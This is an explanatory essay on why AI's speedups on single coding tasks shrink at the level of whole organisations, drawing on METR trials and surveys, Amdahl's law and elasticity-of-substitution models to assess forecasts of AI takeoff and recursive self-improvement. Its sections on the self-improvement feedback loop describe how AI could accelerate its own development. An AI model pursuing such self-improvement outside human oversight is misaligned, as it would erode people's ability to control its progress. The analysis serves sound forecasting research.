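# Why AI's Gains on Single Tasks Shrink at the Level of Whole Systems, and What That Means for Forecasts of AI Takeoff

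## From a faster task to a faster AI industry: the chain of inference

AI tools now make many individual tasks several times faster, but the organisations that use them speed up by much less. A task-level gain is how much faster or more productive AI makes work on one bounded task, such as writing a function. A system-level gain is how much more finished output the whole process or organisation delivers as a result. The gap between the two matters for forecasts about AI because AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. How soon much more powerful systems arrive therefore depends partly on how much a programmer's extra speed contributes to a better model.

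*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that, in ordinary software work, developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tool recorded 180% more coding activity but made only 30% more releases. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet by October AI capabilities there were advancing only about twice as fast as before. The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. The twofold figure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for that figure as roughly 1.3 to 3.

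### How software gets made

Programmers write source code in plain-text files. They periodically save a group of related changes, with a short description, as a commit that anyone on the project can later reverse. Larger projects also keep a list of issues, where developers describe what needs doing and discuss the requirements. Once they agree, one of them takes on the issue and works on a branch, a separate line of the codebase where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else.

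When the work is ready, the developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase. Other developers review the code, ask for modifications and, if satisfied, merge it into the main branch. Later, the team packages the merged changes into a release, with a version number and a list of what changed.

AI tools have taken on the steps in this sequence starting with the earliest. The first widely used tools, which Demirer and colleagues classify as autocomplete, suggest code as the developer types and don't help with any other step. Synchronous agents write and edit files alongside the developer. Asynchronous agents work on an assigned task unattended and submit an entire pull request, which a person still has to review before it can be merged.

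People also decide what is worth building and when the result is fit to ship. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists the steps that held up shipping all along: product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and the release process. If a change takes a day to write and then waits three days for a reviewer, writing it in ten minutes brings delivery forward by less than a day. The gain may be even smaller, because the reviewer's queue grows when everyone else writes faster too.

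A firm can partly choose how much of this work must be done by humans. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Even so, the company reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

### How AI research gets done

Research at an AI company uses the same software machinery, but its aim is to find better methods for making models, and most candidate methods fail. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The ideas that work then go into a training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

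An idea might be a technique that could improve performance, or a guess at why a model behaves as it does. Generating such ideas is easy, but choosing among them is harder because testing each one takes staff time and computing power. AI systems have begun to help with the choice. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

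AI agents are strongest at implementation, which means writing and debugging the code and assembling the data. The experiment then has to run on specialised chips, sometimes across many machines that somebody must watch for signs of failure. These chips provide the company's experiment compute, the computing power available for trying out research ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An agent that writes an experiment's code in minutes does not by itself shorten the hours or days the experiment takes to run.

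Interpretation comes next, and although AI can draw the charts and find patterns across runs, someone has to judge whether a result is real and whether it will hold in a much larger model. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and devised and ran every experiment themselves. They did far better than two human researchers had done in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

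Training the new model is the slowest single step and can take months. Large runs also have to be managed with rules of thumb and adjustments along the way, and Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI does this. So a person may still have to choose the problem, interpret the result and intervene during the final run, while between those points the work waits for chips.

### Takeoff and the feedback loop

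Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasts differ on how long this will take. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without additional chips. Other forecasters expect limits on chips and experiments, or the growing difficulty of the research, to slow takeoff or stop it early.

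Forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on a feedback loop in which AI does some of the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does more of that research or does it better. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

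Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion need not follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the loop may run short of something the machine cannot produce by thinking, such as computing power or data. Good also assumed a machine that already outdoes people at everything. His argument does not cover today's AI, which outdoes people at some stages of research and trails them at others.

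The usual name for the loop, recursive self-improvement, has caused much confusion because people define it differently. According to a research note from METR (2026), some writers apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help to make better models, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to improvement that needs no people. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the phrase as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Anthropic wrote earlier that year that it was "not there yet", which is compatible with Kavukcuoglu's statement because Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that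 autonomously designs and develops its own successor.

### Four inferences

The evidence is mostly about people writing code faster. Forecasting takeoff from it requires four inferences: from task speed to researcher uplift, from researcher uplift to research speedup, from research speedup to overall AI progress, and from faster progress to a loop that sustains itself. The gain can shrink at each step, and an error at any step can make the forecast too high or too low. Treating an eightfold rise in code as an eightfold rise in progress skips most of these steps. So does concluding from a 30% rise in software releases that AI research cannot speed up much, because an AI laboratory's output is better training methods, and its bottlenecks may be different.

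**From task speed to researcher uplift.** Researcher uplift is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift means that the company would be just as well off if its technical staff gave up AI and did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Coding four times as fast gives a smaller uplift, because researchers do much besides coding and some of the extra code is worth little. For example, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has seen colleagues produce code that nobody would have written by hand, including a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and a reworking of a project's whole statistical method for one check.

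Measuring the uplift is also hard. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026 about its Mythos Preview model, the median respondent reported producing around four times as much as they would without AI. Redwood Research's best guess for the uplift from the same model, held with low confidence, was about 1.55. The estimates differ partly because the poll asked about output on the respondents' own projects, which can rise a lot while the company gains much less.

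**From researcher uplift to research speedup.** Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods that turn computing power into capable models. That rate depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour. Researchers who think and code faster still have the same number of chips, so they soon have more experiments ready than they can run. For this reason, according to *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, speeding up labour fivefold need not make research go five times faster.

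AI assistance also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But some of the lost speedup may be recoverable, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and faster staff can choose more carefully which experiments to run. Redwood Research estimates that a true fourfold uplift speeds up research by a factor of about 2.15.

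**From research speedup to overall AI progress.** Models improve because algorithms get better and because companies train models with more computing power. Faster research directly speeds up only the improvement in algorithms. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, then research 2.15 times as fast makes AI overall improve about 1.75 times as fast.

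The two sources may not be separable in this way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a burst of new ideas would help little until the chips needed to use them were available. They also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks with easily checked answers, including tuning its own algorithms, while its broader usefulness improves more slowly.

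The reverse inference is also difficult, because a visible speed-up in progress could come from AI, more chips or more staff. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

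**From faster progress to a loop that sustains itself.** AI could double the pace of progress and leave it there. For the loop to sustain itself, each advance has to make the next proportional advance come sooner, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues express the requirement as a product of three numbers:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The variable *r* measures the returns to research effort, as the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. The variable *e* is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and *c* is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. As the technology advances, growth speeds up if the product *r* × *e* × *c* is above 1 and slows down if it is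 below 1.

Because the three numbers multiply, one low value can offset two high ones. With made-up values of 1.2 for *r*, 0.5 for *e* and 1.5 for *c*, the product is 0.9 and the acceleration dies out. If *e* is 0.6 instead, the product is 1.08 and the acceleration continues. The shrinkage between a faster task and faster research lowers *e*, and METR considers the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop.

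All three numbers can change over time. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model needs, progress can speed up and then stall because the others haven't improved. If better AI brings in more revenue to buy more chips, that creates another feedback loop, which the formula leaves out.

The speed of progress also does not directly show whether AI self-improvement is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the logic of an epidemic's reproduction number to whether a small improvement grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. In this model, the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification, for instance because of new chips.

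## Speed, value and uplift: what a productivity figure measures

A company that reports a fourfold productivity gain from AI could mean at least five different things. When Anthropic published such a figure in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that outsiders could not tell what the company meant by it.

Three of the possible meanings describe one person's work, and METR (2026) defines them in a note on how people change tasks once AI is available. Uplift on old tasks is the number of hours a person's pre-AI tasks used to take, divided by the number they would take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the number of hours this week's tasks, chosen with AI available, would take without it, divided by the number they actually take. Uplift in value is the value of this week's output divided by the value of a pre-AI week's output, whatever tasks went into each.

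The other two meanings describe a whole company, and Greenblatt defines both by asking what would make up for the loss of AI. Serial labour acceleration, his term for researcher uplift, is how many times faster all the staff would have to work. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more staff the company would need, if the new staff had similar skills and knew the company equally well. He considers a fourfold parallel acceleration much less useful than a fourfold serial one. Extra people have to divide up the work and keep each other informed. They also can't start a step until the result it depends on is ready, and faster staff would produce that result sooner.

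### One week, five answers

One of METR's examples, scaled here to a 40-hour week, concerns an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. AI cuts the pull request to one hour, while the document still takes one. The value of the week's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so neither is worth much without the other. To get the most value, the engineer spends half the week on each, before and after AI. Output goes from 20 documents and 4 pull requests to 20 of each.

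With AI, the old week's work would take 24 hours instead of 40, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67. Without AI, the new week's work would take 120 hours instead of 40, so the uplift on new tasks is 3. The value of the work rises from √(20 × 4) ≈ 8.9 to √(20 × 20) = 20, so the uplift in value is 2.24.

To calculate the company-wide measures, suppose that half the technical staff are engineers like this one and half are researchers whom AI doesn't help, and that the company's output is the square root of the product of the two groups' outputs. The company then produces √2.24, or about 1.5, times as much as before. It would produce the same amount without AI if everyone worked 1.5 times as fast. If doubling the staff raised output by only 50% because of the extra coordination, the company would need twice as many people to produce that much without AI.

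| Measure | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | How many times faster could the engineer do the old week's work? | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | How many times more is the engineer's week worth? | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | How many times longer would the new week's work take without AI? | 3 |
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would all staff have to work without AI? | 1.5 |
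| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff would the company need without AI? | 2 |

METR shows that, under certain assumptions, the uplift in value always falls between the two measures of time saved. With AI, the engineer could repeat the old week's work in 24 hours, and so could do 1.67 times as much of everything in 40 hours. Any other mix of work that the engineer prefers must be worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least 1.67.

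The maximum comes from imagining the engineer without AI but with 120 hours. That is enough time to reproduce the new week's output exactly, but doing so would be a poor use of the time, because pull requests once again take a long time to produce. About 45 documents and 9 pull requests would be worth just as much and take only about 90 hours, roughly 2.24 times the original week.

The argument assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time where it produces the most value. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Someone who overrates AI, or who uses it partly for practice, can fall outside these limits.

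The choice of measure matters more the more AI speeds up the work. If AI only halves the time for a pull request that used to take one hour, the three individual measures come to 1.33, 1.41 and 1.5, so it matters little which one a company quotes. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, the highest figure is nearly twice the lowest.

### Why 90% of the code is not a tenfold gain

Companies also quote the share of their code that AI writes. A 90% share would mean that people now produce ten times as much only if they still wrote as many lines by hand as before, the AI's lines were worth as much as theirs, and directing and checking the AI took no time.

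AI can write 90% of an engineer's code with very little gain in productivity. This happens if the engineer still writes the usual 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of throwaway scripts. It also happens if AI writes 90 of the usual 100 lines and the engineer spends the time saved explaining the task and fixing the result.

By October 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. That month, Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. His Redwood Research article, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, also shows how much the share depends on what counts as code. He thought the average across Anthropic was nearer 50% for code that engineers merged into a shared codebase, but probably closer to 90% if the count included everything that was at all useful,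 such as scripts run only once.

A few months later, some engineers reported a share of 100%. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Turning that share into a multiple in the same way would give an infinite gain. The share also can't rise above 100%, however much more productive the engineers become.

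Line counts can also mislead because AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa compared the code that ten developers wrote with and without AI in a METR trial in early 2025. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. The range is wide, and the models were much weaker than today's, so the result is limited evidence of how wordy AI code is now.

### Work that people do only because AI makes it cheap

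METR uses "Cadillac task" to mean a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time saved would suggest.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no such apps before, even when earlier AI tools had made them easier to build, so they can't have been worth much to him.

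A small amount of this work can dominate a speed figure. In another of METR's examples, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI saves no time on the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it. The uplift on new tasks is therefore 3.9, although the academic has gained only a small website.

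People's choices put rough limits on what such work is worth. Suppose someone uses AI to write a tool in an hour that would take 25 hours by hand. Kwa reasons that the tool must be worth at least an hour of their ordinary work, or they would have done that work instead. If they didn't think the tool was worth writing before AI, it is probably worth less than 25 hours of ordinary work. A speed figure counts it as 25 hours wherever its value falls in that range. Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can therefore overstate the gain in value by any amount, if AI makes the new work fast enough.

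Not all of the extra work is trivial, though. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. In 44 answers, technical staff described in usable detail what they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. Only one respondent said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. About a third of the answers described work in an unfamiliar codebase, language or area, and a quarter described tasks the respondents would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. One respondent had taken on a programming problem that "would otherwise take weeks".

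Technical staff at JetBrains also reported that the agents had saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. People who used an agent only for coding reported 3 hours, while those who also used it for at least two other kinds of work, such as research or planning, reported 10. Asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Some of that learning may prove useful later. But people would probably not have spent part of those 10 hours on the work without AI, so an employer who counts all 10 as time saved will overestimate the gain.

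The company's usage records also show that engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. Commits leave out design, review and research, so they may miss some of the extra work. The engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a company pushed its staff to use them more.

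### Randomised trials up to early 2025

Before coding agents became common, the main evidence came from companies that gave AI tools to some developers and not others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 with GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

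The trials involved thousands of people doing their normal jobs, but pull requests are an imperfect measure of how much they achieved, because developers with AI might split the same work into more pull requests. The gains seemed larger for recent hires than for people who had been at Microsoft longer, although the difference was not statistically significant. Between 30% and 40% of the engineers never tried the tool, so the 26% figure applies only to those who did.

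METR avoided the problem of splitting by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real issues from those projects, which took about two hours each on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each issue. The developers recorded how long each one took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

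Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten conventions that the AI did not follow.

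The slowdown applied to the models of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to experts working on code they already knew, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially. The mistaken beliefs matter more today, because much of the later evidence depends on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### Why the second trial failed

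In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

METR (2026) estimated that the original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimated that the new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

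METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

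Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Developers would set an agent to work and do something else while they waited. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes directing it, the task could count as ten minutes or an hour. Running several agents at once makes this problem worse.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to explore how much the missing tasks might affect the estimated speedup. Across the whole sample, AI sped work up by 6%. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, the speedup was 12%, and the developer who gained most worked 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate to 20%.

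That calculation is deliberately biased towards a high figure, and 20% is still far below the gains many developers report. But it assumes that the missing tasks resemble those in the sample. Cutting a job from 20 hours to two with AI is a tenfold speedup, and if developers kept many such jobs out of the sample, the calculation would miss most of the effect.

### Three times the speed, up to twice the value

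METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking them to estimate how AI changed both the speed and the value of their work. Respondents included software engineers, AI researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

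One of the value questions asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The second question is a version of parallel labour acceleration for a single person. METR expected higher answers to it, since several people can't divide one person's work perfectly, but the answers were not clearly higher. Respondents may not have separated the two ideas as clearly as they are separated in the definitions.

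METR had expected people to report larger gains in speed than in value, because they would be spending time on quick but less important work. It was surprised that the gap was not larger. People may spend less time on Cadillac tasks than METR thought, or they may have found value hard to judge and given an answer close to their sense of speed.

Several facts suggest that the value figures are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

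The survey also asked about past and future gains in value. People put theirs at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time. They thought they had cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually slowed down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its 2025 figure may still be right, but its agreement with the developers' estimate does not make it accurate.

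### What each design can measure

A trial that fixes the tasks in advance, as METR's did in 2025, measures something close to uplift on old tasks. It can show whether AI saves time on those tasks, but not what people gain by taking on different ones. Counting pull requests, as Cui and colleagues did, allows the mix of work to change but counts a trivial pull request the same as an important one. Survey respondents can estimate value directly, but they have to imagine their work without AI, and fewer of them have recently worked without it.

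METR has considered running a trial in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to keep particular tasks out of the trial, but more of them would refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise.

METR's newest design lets every participant use AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

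Because everyone in the pilot did the same task, nobody could inflate the result by choosing work that suited the AI. But the pilot compared two models with each other, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task was also easy to score, unlike deciding which experiment to run or whether to trust a surprising finding.

None of these designs measures serial or parallel labour acceleration directly, because both concern a whole company and no AI company is likely to stop using AI for a month to measure them. METR recommends that surveys inside AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees create with AI, since managers and researchers may judge this better than the employees do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how quickly the company's models are improving,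 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

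## Amdahl's law and how easily one kind of work replaces another

If a company's uplift hasn't been measured directly, it has to be estimated from the gains on single tasks. The estimate requires the speedup on a task, the share of working time the task took before the speedup, and some idea of how far extra output from that task can make up for a shortage of other work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, covers the case in which the extra output can't make up for any of that shortage.

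### Deriving the law

Suppose an engineer's day has length 1 and a fraction *p* of it goes on writing code. AI makes the writing *s* times as fast and leaves the rest of the day alone. The code now takes *p*/*s* of a day and the other work still takes 1 − *p*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 30% of an engineer's day and AI makes it ten times as fast, the coding shrinks from 0.3 of a day to 0.03 and the whole day's work takes 0.73 of a day. The engineer is then 1.37 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the work would still take 0.7 of a day, a speedup of 1.43. With coding ten times as fast, cutting the time spent on other work by a tenth would help more than making the coding instantaneous, because it would bring the total down to 0.66 of a day, a speedup of 1.52.

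The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer who opposed the enthusiasm at the time for computers with many processors working side by side. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were data-management "housekeeping", which had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Throughput could therefore rise only five to seven times, however many processors shared the remaining work. His paper contains no equations, and later writers put the argument into the formula above.

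Amdahl's law assumes that an engineer does the same tasks as before in the same proportions, so its result is what METR calls uplift on old tasks. In METR's example of documents and pull requests, half the week's work became five times as fast. The law gives a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.67, which matches the result from METR's definition.

The law also adds the times together, as if each task had to finish before the next began. An agent that writes code while the engineer sits in a meeting breaks this assumption. If all the coding ran in the background and needed no attention, the day's work would take 0.7 of a day even if the agent wrote no faster than the engineer. Overlap lets the engineer reach the limit of 1.43 without a faster agent, but it doesn't raise the limit.

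Finally, the law assumes that changes in what people know don't affect how long the other work takes. People who write code by hand come to understand it, which helps them explain it and fix it later. If losing that knowledge lengthened the other work from 0.7 to 0.8 of a day, coding ten times as fast would make the whole day's work 1.2 times as fast, instead of 1.37 times. Practice with AI could also shorten the other work, and then the law's estimate of the speedup would be too low.

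### Letting one kind of work make up for another

A researcher who can suddenly write code eight times as fast will take on a different mix of tasks. How much the extra code is worth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when one becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other. Inputs are complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Left and right shoes, an example from Kwa, are strong complements because a second left shoe is no use without another right one, while butter and margarine are close substitutes.

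The standard formula for combining two such inputs is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

output = [b × x^((e − 1)/e) + (1 − b) × y^((e − 1)/e)]^(e/(e − 1))

Here *x* and *y* are the amounts of code and other work, each as a multiple of its amount before AI. The share of time spent on coding before AI is *b*, and the elasticity is *e*, which is unrelated to the *e* in the feedback-loop formula. Before AI, *x*, *y* and output all equal 1.

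AI then makes each hour of coding produce *g* times as much code. Researchers who want the most output from their day will divide their time so that the last minute of coding is worth as much as the last minute of anything else. The share of time they spend on coding becomes

b × g^(e − 1) / [b × g^(e − 1) + (1 − b)]

Putting the resulting amounts of code and other work back into the production function gives the researcher uplift *U*, in the form that Kwa uses:

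U = [b × g^(e − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(e − 1))

When *e* is 0, both exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to 1/((1 − b) + b/g), which is Amdahl's law with different letters. An elasticity of 0 means that code is useful only in a fixed proportion to other work, so the fixed list that Amdahl's law assumes is also the best one to choose.

The table shows a researcher who used to spend half the day coding and now codes eight times as fast.

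| Elasticity | Uplift | Uplift if coding took no time | Share of the day on coding, at eight times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4 | 26% |
| 1 | 2.83 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 | no limit | 89% |

The formula divides by zero when the elasticity is exactly 1, but as the elasticity approaches 1, the uplift approaches g^b, which here is the square root of 8. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case. METR's example of an engineer fits it, because the engineer's output was the square root of the product of documents and pull requests.

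The gain has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1. In that range *e* − 1 is negative, so the coding term shrinks towards zero as coding gets faster, and only the term for the other work remains. Researchers would stop spending time on code and do twice as much of the other work, so the limit at an elasticity of 0 is 2. At 0.5 the limit is 4, because extra code can partly replace the work that is still scarce.

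If the elasticity is 1 or higher, enough code can make up for any shortage of other work, so the uplift has no ceiling. It may still grow slowly, since at an elasticity of 1 coding has to become four times as fast for the uplift to double. Below 1 there is a ceiling, but it doesn't always matter. At 0.9 the ceiling is 1,024, and a researcher who codes eight times as fast gets an uplift of 2.68, almost the same as at 1.

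Kwa warns that an uplift estimate that starts from coding speed alone depends heavily on the elasticity, and the table supports his warning. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity between AI and human effort in software work at 0.25.

The formula also assumes that people can move freely to whatever work is scarce. Companies can't always arrange that, since a junior programmer with spare time may not be qualified to approve a release. If everyone kept the old half-and-half split, the uplift at an elasticity of 0.25 would fall from 1.95 to 1.26. At an elasticity of 0 there would be no gain, because the extra code would go unused.

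### Weak links

Economists arrived at low elasticities of substitution while trying to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models products that require many tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin the result. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, the O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer defines each worker's skill as the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is proportional to all these fractions multiplied together.

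If each of ten tasks preserves 95% of a product's value, the product keeps 60% of its full value. Making one task flawless raises that to 63%. But if the other nine are already flawless, perfecting the last raises it from 95% to 100%, so the same improvement is worth more when the other tasks are done well. Kremer assumes that the number of tasks is fixed, that mistakes are independent, and that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one. His theory is about quality, so it is a useful check on figures for speed. If AI speeds up a step but lowers the share of value it preserves from 99% to 90%, everything the team ships loses about 9% of its value.

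In a sequential version of his model, where workers can discard faulty items along the way, Kremer finds that firms put their most skilled people at the end, because a late mistake destroys all the earlier work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies O-ring theory to AI and adds a cost for each hand-off, so the gain depends on the order of the tasks as well as on the share that AI can do. Three AI steps in a row might need one hand-off to a person, while three scattered between human steps would need three.

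Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, used the CES function to describe a scale with Kremer's case at one end. Suppose AI makes three of four equally important steps eight times as productive and nobody moves to the fourth. If the steps are perfect substitutes, output rises to 6.25 times its original level, the ordinary average of 8, 8, 8 and 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, it rises to 4.76 times, and with 0.5, to 2.91 times. At 0, output doesn't rise at all, because the fourth step limits it. Jones also found that complementarity often mattered less than one might expect, because firms could substitute around a problem.

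Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the same reasoning to automation over time. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while services that improve slowly expand. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The last column of the table shows the same shift within one job. At an elasticity of 0, coding becomes so fast that it falls from half the day to a ninth of it.

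They then let machines take over some of the tasks that produce new ideas. If the elasticity is below 1 and ideas get harder to find, automating a fixed share of those tasks gives research a one-off boost, and growth then returns to its old long-run rate. At an elasticity of 1, the same step raises the long-run growth rate. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, steady growth is possible even with an elasticity below 1, because the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

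With an elasticity below 1, growth can explode only if machines do every task. Above 1, accumulating capital would make growth explode even without automation, which is one reason Aghion and colleagues regard values below 1 as the natural case.

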